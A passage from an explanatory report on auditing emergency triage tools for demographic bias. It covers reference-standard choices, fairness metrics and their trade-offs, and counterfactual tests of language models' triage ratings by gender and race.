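All three labels are defensible. Saving money was one of the programme's aims, and high-cost patients are often very ill. Yet the choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Doctors' judgment corrected little of the original bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

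The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. With this label and the same inputs and training process, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

Counting chronic conditions has a weakness too, since a condition appears in the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. People with poor access to care will have some undiagnosed illnesses. The blood pressure readings and laboratory results gave the team a useful second measure of how ill patients were.

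Triage developers face similar choices about inputs as well as labels. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) points out that insurance, earlier emergency visits, access to primary care and unstable housing can help predict what happens to a patient, but can also reflect unequal access to care. If the label also reflects unequal access, a model that uses these inputs may look more accurate while getting worse at recognising need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested AEquity, a method that can help developers compare labels, on 1,024 patients from the cost example. AEquity can only compare the labels a hospital has, though, and all of them may be poor.

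### Outcomes that depend on clinicians

Apart from death, every outcome that TriageGO predicts depends partly on a clinician's decision, and doctors have the most discretion over admission.

Coggan, Bischops and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, analysed 339,400 visits to a children's emergency department in Boston. They matched visits by Black and white children on characteristics such as main complaint, vital signs, insurance and medical history. Black children had 30% lower odds than white children of being assigned triage level 2. Among children assigned level 2, Black children had 14% lower odds of being admitted.

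These findings are hard to reconcile if admission is a measure of medical need. If nurses required more serious signs before giving a Black child level 2, the Black children at that level should have been sicker on average, and doctors should have admitted more of them, but they admitted fewer. Perhaps the nurses actually gave Black children level 2 for less serious signs, or perhaps the doctors also admitted Black children less readily. An auditor who uses admission as the reference standard assumes the first explanation without testing it.

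Coggan and colleagues have some evidence for the second. The racial gap in admission shrank as heart rate, breathing and oxygen readings became more abnormal, so it was widest where doctors had the most room for judgment. The matching can't rule out unrecorded differences in illness. Still, it would be rash to treat admission at this hospital as a neutral measure of need.

The team then trained a model to predict admission. Using only information from the start of a visit, it ranked an admitted child above a discharged child about 92% of the time. It also gave more weight to a non-urgent triage level when the child was Black or Hispanic. A high score like this means that the model predicts doctors' decisions well, but those decisions may still have been wrong.

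**Early treatment can prevent the outcome an auditor uses to judge urgency.** Consider an auditor who counts a case as urgent only if the patient needs intensive care or dies. A man with a severe allergic reaction is rated urgent, gets adrenaline within minutes and goes home, so he looks overtriaged. A woman with the same reaction waits too long and needs a ventilator, so her case counts as urgent. When staff treat one group faster, that group will have fewer bad outcomes, and a tool that correctly rates the group's patients as urgent will seem to overtriage them.

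Mental health visits raise a similar difficulty. A study described by PECARN, an American research network for children's emergency care, compared triage levels with later events in 78,411 behavioural health visits. The study classed 57% of visits as overtriage, according to ALiEM, an education site for emergency doctors. It also found that the odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children. The undertriage figures are worrying, but some of the overtriage may be good care. If a suicidal teenager came to no harm because staff watched her closely, the close watching may seem unnecessary in hindsight.

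**An audit that excludes patients who leave early loses their outcomes and can miss the harm it is meant to detect.** At Yale New Haven Hospital, Black, Hispanic and Spanish-speaking patients were more likely to have others skip ahead of them and more likely to leave before treatment was complete, according to Yale Daily News' *Black, Hispanic and low-income patients deprioritized in YNHH emergency room lines*. Sax and colleagues excluded patients who left without seeing a clinician or against medical advice, which is normal in research.

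Suppose a tool undertriages 15 of 100 urgent patients in one group and 10 of 100 in another. Eight of the undertriaged patients in the first group and two in the second give up and go home. The hospital has outcomes only for those who stayed, so the auditor finds a lower undertriage rate in the first group (7 of 92, or 7.6%) than in the second (8 of 98, or 8.2%), even though the first group's actual rate is higher.

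Later visits can recover some of the missing cases. In *Undertriage for Children With Caregivers Preferring Languages Other Than English*, a child triaged at level 4 or 5 counted as undertriaged if the visit led to admission or heavy use of resources, or if a return visit led to admission. The rate was 3.7% when caregivers preferred English, 4.6% for Spanish and 5.9% for other languages. A return visit to a different hospital will still be missing unless the two hospitals share records.

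### Counting resources

Resource counts suit the Emergency Severity Index because levels 3 to 5 predict resource use, so an auditor only has to check whether the prediction came true. But the counts depend on what doctors order, and *Association of Race and Ethnicity With Triage Emergency Severity Index Scores* (Joseph, Landry and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research suggesting that doctors order fewer diagnostic tests for non-white patients. If a Black patient and an equally ill white patient are both assigned level 4, which predicts one resource, and the doctor orders a blood test for the first but a blood test and a scan for the second, the audit will count the first score as correct and the second as undertriage.

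The level a nurse assigns can also affect how many resources the patient uses. A patient assigned level 4 may go to a fast track where staff do little testing, so the patient uses only one resource and the level seems correct. Among patients with the same level, *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (2026) found differences in care by age, insurance and language, most clearly at levels 1 to 3.

Gaps in the record cause more mundane errors. Sax and colleagues couldn't count stitches as a resource because the hospitals didn't record them consistently. If a patient needed only stitches and the nurse correctly assigned level 4, the study would therefore count the patient as using no resources and as overtriaged. The study found more overtriage among men and younger adults. If these groups come in with more cuts, the missing stitches may explain a little of the difference.

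In the Boston study, girls look sicker when severity is measured by the resources used than when it is measured by admission. They were more likely than matched boys to have laboratory tests and intravenous drugs, but less likely to be admitted after receiving them. Coggan and colleagues suggest that doctors may be overtesting girls, although doctors could also be admitting too few of them.

Resource counts and clinical interventions may also affect Sax and colleagues' finding that nurses undertriaged women less often than men. If doctors missed a woman's heart attack and sent her home without urgent treatment, the rules could not identify her as undertriaged. The finding may still be correct, but an auditor shouldn't cite it as proof that triage favours women.

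### Pulse oximeters and errors in the data

Errors can come from instruments as well as from people's decisions, and a faulty instrument can mislead the tool and the auditor in the same direction. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case on hidden low blood oxygen, cites a study of patients whose pulse oximeters read 92% to 96%. Their true oxygen saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients.

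Suppose a Black patient's true oxygen saturation is 87% but the oximeter reads 94%, so the triage model recommends level 3. A doctor later sees a similar reading, decides the patient doesn't need oxygen and sends them home. The hospital's record contains a normal reading, a low predicted risk and a discharge. An auditor who uses admission as the standard would count the model's recommendation as correct. If the developer retrains the model on this record, the error enters the training data both as an input (the reading) and as a label (the discharge).

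Researchers still disagree about the size of the problem. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* notes that later studies reached inconsistent conclusions, and that race is an imperfect guide to skin colour. An auditor whose records list race but not skin colour may therefore misjudge which patients are at risk. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) attributes the bias to melanin's effect on the mixed-wavelength light in commercial devices and models how single-wavelength light could reduce it.

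Until hospitals have better oximeters, an auditor can compare the readings with oxygen levels measured directly in arterial blood samples. Doctors usually take these samples only from patients they already suspect are ill, so the comparison will leave out many of the people who were sent home because of a falsely normal reading.

### Blinded expert review

A blinded review comes closest to showing whether the triage level was right given what staff could know at the time. Two clinicians each assign a level using only the information available at triage, and a third can settle disagreements. At ten minutes a chart, two reviewers would need about 133 hours in total for 400 visits, which is more than the 115 hours Stanford's audits took on average from start to finish.

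Hiding the outcome from reviewers matters because someone who knows that a patient died of sepsis will find it hard to read "tired, slight fever" as a level 3 complaint. In the Korean test of language models, three experts set the correct levels in hindsight. That is a reasonable way to judge who needed urgent care, but a less fair way to judge what a nurse should have spotted. Reviewers can answer both questions if they record a level first and then see the outcome.

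Blinding doesn't remove bias from the notes. If a nurse wrote "crushing chest pain" for a man and "anxious, chest discomfort" for a woman who described the same symptoms, the reviewers will base their ratings on two different descriptions. They may also share the nurse's assumptions. Removing names and references to race helps with that, but it doesn't change how the nurse described the symptoms.

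Acted cases avoid both problems because the researcher chooses the illness. *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities* (2026) filmed three versions of each of four cases, with a white, a Black or a Hispanic actor as the patient, and took the correct levels from the index's handbook. Each nurse saw one randomly chosen version of each case. The nurses undertriaged 24% of the Hispanic patients, 22% of the Black patients and 18% of the white patients.

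With 191 nurses and 721 ratings, those differences could easily be chance. After adjustment, the odds of undertriage were 68% higher for Hispanic patients than for white patients, with a confidence interval that only just excluded no difference. The odds were also higher for Black patients, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 24% of the invited nurses took part, and rating a film isn't the same as working a busy shift. But unlike the results from hospital records, the experiment's results can't be explained by white patients arriving with more serious illnesses.

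### Using two standards

Sax and colleagues combined automated rules with clinician review, an approach a hospital could copy on a smaller scale. They applied the rules to every visit and had pairs of clinicians review 200 randomly chosen records without seeing the rules' classifications. The clinicians and the rules agreed on 96% of the records. That is good agreement, but the remaining 4% is larger than the 3.3% of visits that the rules classed as undertriage. The disagreements involved factors such as pain, long consultations and psychosocial problems, which the rules captured poorly. If such cases are more common in one group, the measured gap between groups could be wrong even though the rules classify most patients correctly.

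An auditor should therefore report where two standards disagree, broken down by group. Suppose Millbrook takes 300 visits by women and 300 by men, all of which ended with a level 3, 4 or 5. It checks each against later outcomes and against blinded review:

| Which standard classes the patient as urgent? | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 6 |
| Outcomes only | 3 | 3 |
| Reviewers only | 18 | 6 |
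| Neither | 273 | 285 |

If urgency is judged by outcomes alone, staff missed nine urgent women and nine urgent men, so there is no gap. If it is judged by expert review, they missed 24 women and 12 men. The 18 women in the third row are the ones to investigate. They may have had severe pain that eased, recovered after prompt treatment, or gone home with an undiagnosed illness. Millbrook could find out which explanation is most common by reading their charts and checking for later visits.

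The two standards should have different weaknesses. Admission and resource use make a poor pair because both depend on what doctors order, and a false oximeter reading can lower both. Tracking outcomes for every visit and having experts review a sample is a better choice, provided the sample includes patients who left early. Outcome data cover enough visits to find rare disasters, and reviewers can recognise urgent patients who never reached intensive care.

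Using two standards costs more and lets managers quote whichever result they prefer. To prevent selective quoting, the protocol should name one as the main standard for judging whether the tool passes. Millbrook has already chosen expert review. It should still publish the outcome-based rates beside the expert-review results, along with the number of cases in each group where the two standards disagree, because sending a seriously ill patient to the waiting room may count as an error under only one standard.

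## Comparing errors and calibration between groups

Once Millbrook has decided which patients needed urgent care, it can sort the patients in each group into four counts. Suppose it does this for 1,500 older and 1,500 younger patients:

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, rated urgent (true positives, TP) | 240 | 120 |
| Urgent, rated non-urgent (false negatives, FN) | 60 | 30 |
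| Non-urgent, rated urgent (false positives, FP) | 160 | 80 |
| Non-urgent, rated non-urgent (true negatives, TN) | 1,040 | 1,270 |

Four common fairness measures can be calculated directly from these counts. N is the number of patients in the group, and t is the predicted risk above which the tool rates a patient urgent.

| Measure | Formula | Older | Younger | Harm it captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
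| Undertriage rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | 20% | Urgent patients wait too long |
| Overtriage rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 13.3% | 5.9% | Non-urgent patients take beds and staff from sicker ones |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 60% | If low, staff stop trusting urgent ratings for that group |
| Net benefit | TP/N − [t/(1 − t)] × FP/N | 0.149 | 0.075 | If low, the false alarms cancel out much of the good the tool does |

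The choice of denominator for the undertriage rate can distort comparisons between groups. Sax and colleagues' 3.3% was a share of all visits. Calculated that way, undertriage here is 4% for older patients and 2% for younger ones, although the tool misses one in five urgent patients in both groups.

### Calibration and net benefit

Calibration needs the tool's predicted risks as well as its final ratings. If r is the predicted risk and q the true chance that the patient is urgent, the auditor fits this line for each group:

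ln[q/(1 − q)] = a + b × ln[r/(1 − r)]

The **calibration intercept** is the value of a when b is fixed at 1, and it should be 0. A positive intercept means that the tool underestimates the group's risk, so the whole group waits longer than it should. The **calibration slope** is the value of b when a and b are both estimated, and it should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, so patients with low predictions are sicker than the tool predicts.

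Net benefit depends on how much harm each type of error does. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the decision threshold should follow from those harms, not from a statistical optimum. In their example, surgeons who perform extensive surgery on any ovarian tumour with at least a 10% chance of malignancy accept up to nine needless operations for each necessary one. Millbrook considers one undertriage as harmful as ten overtriages, which implies a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%.

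Raw net benefit is a poor way to compare groups. Older patients score twice as high in the table only because twice as many of them are urgent. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct for this by adding the burden each group starts with:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

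Here p is the share of the group that is urgent, and λ is the share of the harm that prompt treatment prevents. With λ at 1, the older group scores 0.949 and the younger 0.975. If the tool rated nobody urgent, the scores would be 0.8 and 0.9, so the tool narrows the gap from 0.1 to about 0.025.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried this on a diabetes model with 477,558 people from UK Biobank, a research database. Offering prevention to people the model flagged helped every ethnic group, and Asian people most. Picking 5% of people at random also narrowed the gap between Asian and white people, but only by making both groups worse off.

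### Errors across five levels

All these measures treat triage as a choice between urgent and non-urgent. On a five-level scale, rating a level 2 patient as a 4 is worse than rating one as a 3. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients who should be level 2, and the tool undertriages 15 in each. It rates all 15 as level 3 in the first group, but 5 as level 3 and 10 as level 4 in the second. Both groups have an undertriage rate of 15%, although the errors in the second are more serious.

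| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Undertriage rate | 15% | 15% |
| Levels lost per 100 patients | 15 | 25 |
| Levels lost, squared, per 100 patients | 15 | 45 |

An auditor can get the middle row without inventing any weights. The line between urgent and non-urgent can go after level 1, 2, 3 or 4, and an undertriaged patient crosses one line for each level dropped. Counting the undertriaged patients at each line and adding up the counts therefore gives the total number of levels lost. Squaring each patient's levels lost is a stronger choice, since it treats a two-level error as four times as bad as a one-level error.

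A small table of harms works better than either method, because a drop from level 1 to 2 can kill a patient and a drop from 4 to 5 almost never will. The table has one entry for each combination of correct and assigned level, and the patient panel and clinicians fill it in before the audit. The auditor should also compare groups within each correct level. A patient who should be level 4 can only drop one level, so any average across levels will make a group with many minor injuries look well treated.

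Language models often return a triage level without a predicted risk estimate. In that case, the closest alternative to a calibration check is to compare outcomes between patients from different groups who were given the same level.

### Why equal selection rates rarely suit triage

The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool rates urgent, here 26.7% of older patients and 13.3% of younger ones. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. They are also hard to justify in triage, because a group with more urgent patients needs more urgent ratings. The same objection applies to the parity limit in *FUTURE-AI*. Unequal selection rates can still be a useful warning sign when there is good reason to think that two groups are equally ill.

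Equal rates can also hide a real disparity, as happened with the SOFA score in intensive care. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) applied three published rationing plans to 111,885 intensive care stays at 118 US hospitals. Under New York's plan, 83.0% of white patients' stays and 82.5% of Black patients' stays qualified for top priority, a difference that could easily be chance. But 5.1% of the white patients in that tier died, compared with 4.0% of the Black patients. The score overestimated Black patients' risk of death, and a high predicted risk lowers a patient's priority for a bed. Miller and colleagues suggest that one likely reason is the score's use of creatinine to measure kidney function, since creatinine tends to be higher in Black patients than in white patients with the same kidney function.

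To count the patients affected, the researchers raised the cut-off for Black patients until those who qualified had the same odds of death as white patients who qualified, an increase of 2 points. Under the strictest plan, in a severe shortage, this would have given top priority to another 2,601 Black patients' stays, or 15.6% of the total. That figure probably overstates how many patients were wrongly excluded, because a tier's average risk of death is a poor guide to the risk of patients near its cut-off. At scores of 6 to 8, just above that plan's cut-off, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of white patients died, which is a real disparity but a smaller one than 15.6% suggests.

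The same score is much less well calibrated across age groups. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,660 patients on life support, most of them with COVID-19. In the hospitals used to test the models, SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. It predicted 14% for patients over 80, and 31% died. Adding age to the score removed most of this error. It corrected less of the error by race. For Hispanic patients, adding age lowered predicted mortality from 13.2% to 11.9%, but actual mortality was 8.9%.

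Using age in ventilator triage would improve calibration but move older patients further back in the queue. Many states removed age from their triage plans after guidance from the federal civil rights office. An auditor who looked only at calibration would recommend restoring it, so calibration alone can't determine whether a plan should use age.

### Why the measures conflict

In the Millbrook example, undertriage and PPV are equal, but the overtriage rate is more than twice as high for older patients. This follows from arithmetic. The number of true positives is (1 − FNR) × p × N, and the number of false positives is FPR × (1 − p) × N. By the definition of PPV, false positives divided by true positives equals (1 − PPV)/PPV. Putting these together gives the equation that Chouldechova used:

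FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

With 20% of older patients and 10% of younger patients urgent, the two groups come out as:

- Older: (0.2/0.8) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.8 = 13.3%
- Younger: (0.1/0.9) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.8 = 5.9%

If undertriage and PPV are the same in both groups but p differs, overtriage must differ too. Millbrook could equalise overtriage only by making PPV or undertriage unequal. It could overtriage another 100 younger patients, raising their overtriage rate to 13.3% and lowering their PPV to 40%. Or it could lower older patients' overtriage to 5.9% and keep their PPV at 60%, but their undertriage would then rise from 20% to 64%.

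Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The software's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. Both were right about the numbers, but the software couldn't pass both tests because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended.

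Calibration conflicts with equal error rates too. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that a calibrated score can't give two groups the same average score among positive cases and also the same average among negative cases, unless the groups have equal rates of the outcome or prediction is perfect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a perfectly calibrated score for two groups, with the outcome occurring in 50% of one and 30% of the other. At a shared threshold of 0.5, the score missed 28.2% of positive cases in the first group and 52.6% in the second. A well-calibrated triage tool can therefore undertriage the healthier group more often, because a smaller share of its urgent patients score above the threshold.

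### What an auditor should conclude

The auditor has to choose which measure to prioritize, and in ordinary triage the choice is fairly clear. Undertriage harms the group's own patients, while overtriage mostly harms others, so the protocol should limit the gap in undertriage between groups and let overtriage and PPV differ, within reason. The choice is less clear when beds are rationed, because giving a bed to one patient takes it from another.

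A gap in overtriage or PPV can count as evidence of a faulty tool only once the auditor has checked how much of it comes from differences in p between groups. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) provides a case for practising this check. It tested models for three tasks (death in intensive care, failure of a transplanted kidney, and Manchester triage) and compared the results across patient groups. The triage model used ambulance records from a German emergency department. Its red ratings, the most urgent, were correct for 27% of the men who received them and 16% of the women.

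Nearly all of the gap in PPV comes from the difference in case mix. The model found nearly the same share of the truly red patients, 87% of men and 85% of women, but red cases were rarer among women (0.99%, against 1.77% of men). With these figures, the equation gives an overtriage rate of about 4.2% for men and 4.5% for women, assuming the test patients had the same mix as the full dataset. The result for orange, the next colour down, is more worrying. The model found 57% of orange cases among men and only 49% among women, a gap the equation doesn't explain. Roller and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the triage labels were wrong, so even this gap needs checking against a better reference standard.

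Overtriage rates have another weakness, which *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes for courts. A group's false positive rate falls if more low-risk people enter the system, even if nobody already there gets a different decision. If a few hundred more older patients came to Millbrook with sprained wrists and the tool rated them correctly, the older group's overtriage rate would drop, although the same 160 patients would still be overtriaged.

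### Is the conflict large enough to matter?

The conflict is often small, because it grows with the difference in p and many groups have similar values. In Roller and colleagues' triage data, staff had rated 11.3% of men and 9.2% of women orange or red. A tool with 20% undertriage and a PPV of 60% for both would overtriage 6.8% of men and 5.4% of women, a gap few hospitals would worry about. The gap is larger for age. Staff had rated 15.3% of children and 7.1% of over-85s orange or red, and the same tool would overtriage 9.7% of the children and 4.1% of the over-85s.

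Another reply is that the choice of threshold matters more than the trade-off between fairness measures. The German model supports this. Using machine learning alone, it identified 43% of men, 47% of women and 28% of children in the red (most urgent) category. The team then added expert rules to catch more of these patients, which has much the same effect as lowering a threshold. The figures rose to 87%, 85% and 78%, but overall PPV for red fell from 44% to 21%. The main problem with the first version was that it missed more than half of the red patients of both sexes, which an audit focused on the 4-point gap between men and women would have overlooked.

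Trade-offs can be cheap even when resources are short. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated lung cancer screening with enough scans for only 3% of people, and varied the threshold for the most deprived fifth of the population. Across the best available options, the overall benefit changed by 0.8 units per 10,000 people, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth changed by 4.2. (A unit is the difference between one untreated person with the disease and one without it.)

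The conflict also appears in emergency data. Shin and colleagues tried several corrections on models built from 126,819 emergency visits in Boston. Giving some patients more weight in training cut the gap in error rates between age groups by more than 80%, but made the models less accurate at ranking patients. A correction aimed at calibration narrowed the calibration gaps by sex and age, but not consistently the gaps in error rates. If a hospital asks a vendor to reduce bias without naming a measure, the vendor may correct a different one from the one the hospital needs.

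On balance, the replies are right that a hospital should first find a threshold that misses few urgent patients in any group, and then examine any remaining conflict.

### Equal AUROC and unequal undertriage

Vendors often report accuracy as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen urgent patient a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A vendor may show that AUROC is the same for two groups and call the tool fair.

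AUROC measures only how well the tool ranks patients within each group, but a threshold applies the same risk cutoff to both groups. Suppose the tool gives two urgent men risks of 40% and 30%, and two non-urgent men 20% and 10%. It gives two urgent women 20% and 15%, and two non-urgent women 10% and 5%. AUROC is a perfect 1 for each sex, but with a threshold of 25%, the tool finds both urgent men and neither urgent woman. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which dividing every prediction of a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at very high risk would then be advised against the surgery she needed.

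Real scores show the same pattern, though less dramatically. Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, tested the updated SOFA score on 64,015 intensive care patients in Boston. AUROC was 0.77 for both sexes, but the calibration intercept was −0.09 for men and 0.12 for women, so the score slightly overestimated men's risk of death and slightly underestimated women's. In an earlier comparison, *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, AUROC did not vary systematically by ethnicity, but the scores overpredicted deaths in every group, and notably more so for Black and Hispanic patients.

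A difference in AUROC between groups isn't always unfair. In the Boston data, AUROC fell from 0.85 for patients under 45 to 0.72 for those aged 75 and over, perhaps because survival at that age depends on frailty and other illnesses that the score leaves out. The lower AUROC limits how well any threshold can work for older patients, and the hospital should tell its staff about this limit.

Some papers instead report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is even harder to compare between groups because it depends on how common the outcome is. For predicting death in intensive care, Roller and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.62 for white patients and 0.45 for Black patients, a statistically significant difference. Black patients in the test set also died less often (9% against 11%), which would lower their score somewhat even if the model worked equally well for them. This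 can't explain the whole difference, because Hispanic patients died even less often and scored 0.77, although that figure is based on only eight deaths.

### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

The best-known dispute about group error rates in medical AI concerns chest X-rays. For *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained image models on each of three public collections and on all three combined, 707,626 X-rays in total. They counted a patient as underdiagnosed if the model labelled the X-ray "no finding" when the patient was ill, and warned that in triage such a patient would go to the back of the queue.

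The researchers used a single threshold for all patients. In the dataset with the most demographic detail, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The researchers also measured what share of patients labelled "no finding" were ill. This share was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. Fewer young patients were ill to begin with, so a "no finding" label was more often right.

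Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* that these results couldn't show that the models were biased. In one collection, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 had no finding, depending on race, compared with 14% to 21% for women under 40. With differences like that, a single threshold will produce unequal error rates even if the model reads every X-ray equally well. The labels also had the same weakness as nurses' triage levels. They came from radiologists' reports, so a model that copied the radiologists' mistakes would be marked as correct.

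Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had anticipated the first objection. They argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are still desirable when disease is rarer in one group, because the missed patients are just as ill.

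## Swapping patient details to test language models

Error rates are hard to compare between groups partly because patients in different groups arrive with different illnesses. A counterfactual test removes that difference by giving a language model the same case twice with one detail about the patient changed. If the model assigns triage level 3 to a 59-year-old man with abdominal pain and level 4 to a 59-year-old woman with the same pain, pulse and blood pressure, the illness can't explain the different levels.

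The test doesn't require outcomes, demographic records or a reference standard, so a hospital can run it before buying a tool, much as the US civil rights office suggested. It shows whether changing a detail changes a model's answers, but not whether those answers are right.

### How to run the test

1. **Choose the cases.** They can come from real records, a triage handbook or clinicians who write them for the purpose. Auditors often include extra urgent cases so that they have enough to analyse. The flip rate then doesn't predict how often the model would change its answer in a normal week.
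2. **Exclude cases where the trait matters clinically.** A test of gender should leave out pregnancy and prostate complaints, for example.
3. **Change one detail.** Everything else stays the same, word for word.
4. **Run identical cases more than once.** Many language models vary their answers to the same text, even at the setting meant to prevent this. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, ran every prompt 25 times. It also chose traits that matter locally, such as Han or minority ethnicity.
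5. **Calculate the flip rate, the direction and the size of the changes.**

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs. The model rates the woman less urgent in 80 of them and the man less urgent in 40.

- Flip rate = (80 + 40) / 1,000 = 12%
- Net gap = (80 − 40) / 1,000 = 4 percentage points against women
- Mean shift = the average of the woman's level minus the man's level, or 0.04 of a level if every change is a single level

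Random variation raises the flip rate, but over many pairs it gives women and men a lower priority about equally often. The net gap is therefore better evidence of bias. The flip rate is hard to interpret until the auditor knows how often the model changes its answer to an identical prompt.

### Gender in five models

Young and Matthews published their Boston study, EQUITRIAGE, in May 2026. They drew 9,368 case descriptions from hospital records and made an opposite-gender version of each, except for 22 that involved sex-linked conditions. The records contained no names, so Young and Matthews added first names typical of each patient's gender and recorded race. Five models rated both versions under four sets of instructions, producing 374,275 usable answers.

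The table gives the results under the basic instructions. The net gap follows from the flip rate and the ratio. For the last column, the researchers removed name, age and gender from both versions.

| Model | Flip rate | Times the woman was less urgent for each time the man was | Net gap | Flip rate with details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 4.4 points against women | 11.9% |
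| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 1.7 points against women | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.5 points against women | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.5 points against men | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 1.8 points against men | 63.5% |

The gaps for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral could be due to chance. Nemotron's ratio is close to 1, but the model changed its answer so often that its net gap is about as large as Gemini's, in the opposite direction.

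The last column matters more than the study's summary suggests. With the name, age and gender removed, the two versions of a case should be identical, so any remaining flips are random variation. Young and Matthews measured this variation directly only for Gemini, by running 499 cases twice on a different hosting service from the main test. Two answers (0.4%) changed. They did not repeat the check on the other four models, but they treated any flip rate above 5% as a response to gender for all five.

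That limit looks far too low for three of the models. DeepSeek and Mistral changed their answers about as often on identical text as when the gender changed, so most of their flips may be noise. Nearly all of Gemini's flips are responses to the patient's identity. DeepSeek's flips were evenly balanced on identical text but ran more than two to one against women when the text showed the patient's gender, so it still has a gender bias. A hospital that compared only flip rates would rate Gemini and DeepSeek about equal and miss the larger bias in DeepSeek.

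A triage tool that changes its answer on one in eight identical cases is a problem for every patient, whatever its effect on fairness.

### Which patients the bias affects

The gaps for some complaints were much larger than the average across all complaints. For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in only 10. Gemini's ratio for chest pain was 4.83. Women with heart attacks already tend to wait longer than men, so either model could reinforce that harm.

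Age had a less predictable effect. Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those over 65. By contrast, earlier research on people admitted with heart attacks found the largest excess of deaths in younger women. An auditor who tested only the groups known to fare badly in human triage could have missed the effect on older women.

Young and Matthews also tried to separate the effect of the name from that of the stated gender. For DeepSeek, changing only the gender gave a ratio of 1.57, changing only the name within the same gender and race gave 1.02, and changing both gave 2.15. The stated gender seems to cause most of the bias, and a matching name strengthens it.

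Gemini's flip rate was higher when only the gender changed (19.2%) or only the name changed (18.5%) than when both did (11.7%). One simple explanation is that the researchers ran the single-change tests on a different hosting service and compared the results with the original answers. They suggest instead that a matching name makes the model's answers more consistent, since "Keisha, 59-year-old male" is a confusing description. But swapping Keisha for Aaliyah creates no mismatch, and it caused nearly as many flips. To avoid differences between hosting services, a hospital should run every version on the system it intends to use.

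### Ten open models on children's triage

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tested models that a hospital can run on its own computers. The researchers took 352 real visits by children and added one line to each, stating a detail such as the child's race, insurance or need for an interpreter. They instructed the models to ignore such information.

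The researchers first ran each case five times without changes. One of the ten models gave the same answer all five times in only 3.7% of cases, so they dropped it. The table shows how often the other nine changed their answer when a line about the patient's race or language was added. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Medical training | Answer changed | Changed by two or more levels |
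|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, further trained on triage | 7 | Triage cases | 4.6% | 0% |
| MedLLaMA2 | 7 | General medical | 10.5% | 1.6% |
| MedGemma, small | 4 | General medical | 12.6% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, small | 7 | None | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5, larger | 14 | None | 22.8% | 3.0% |
| MedGemma, large | 27 | General medical | 40.5% | 29.7% |
| GPT-OSS, large | 120 | None | 52.8% | 19.7% |
| GPT-OSS, small | 20 | None | 57.7% | 31.2% |
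| MedGemma, large, text only | 27 | General medical | 71.7% | 54.9% |

The text-only MedGemma model gave identical answers in all five repeat runs, so random variation can't explain its result.

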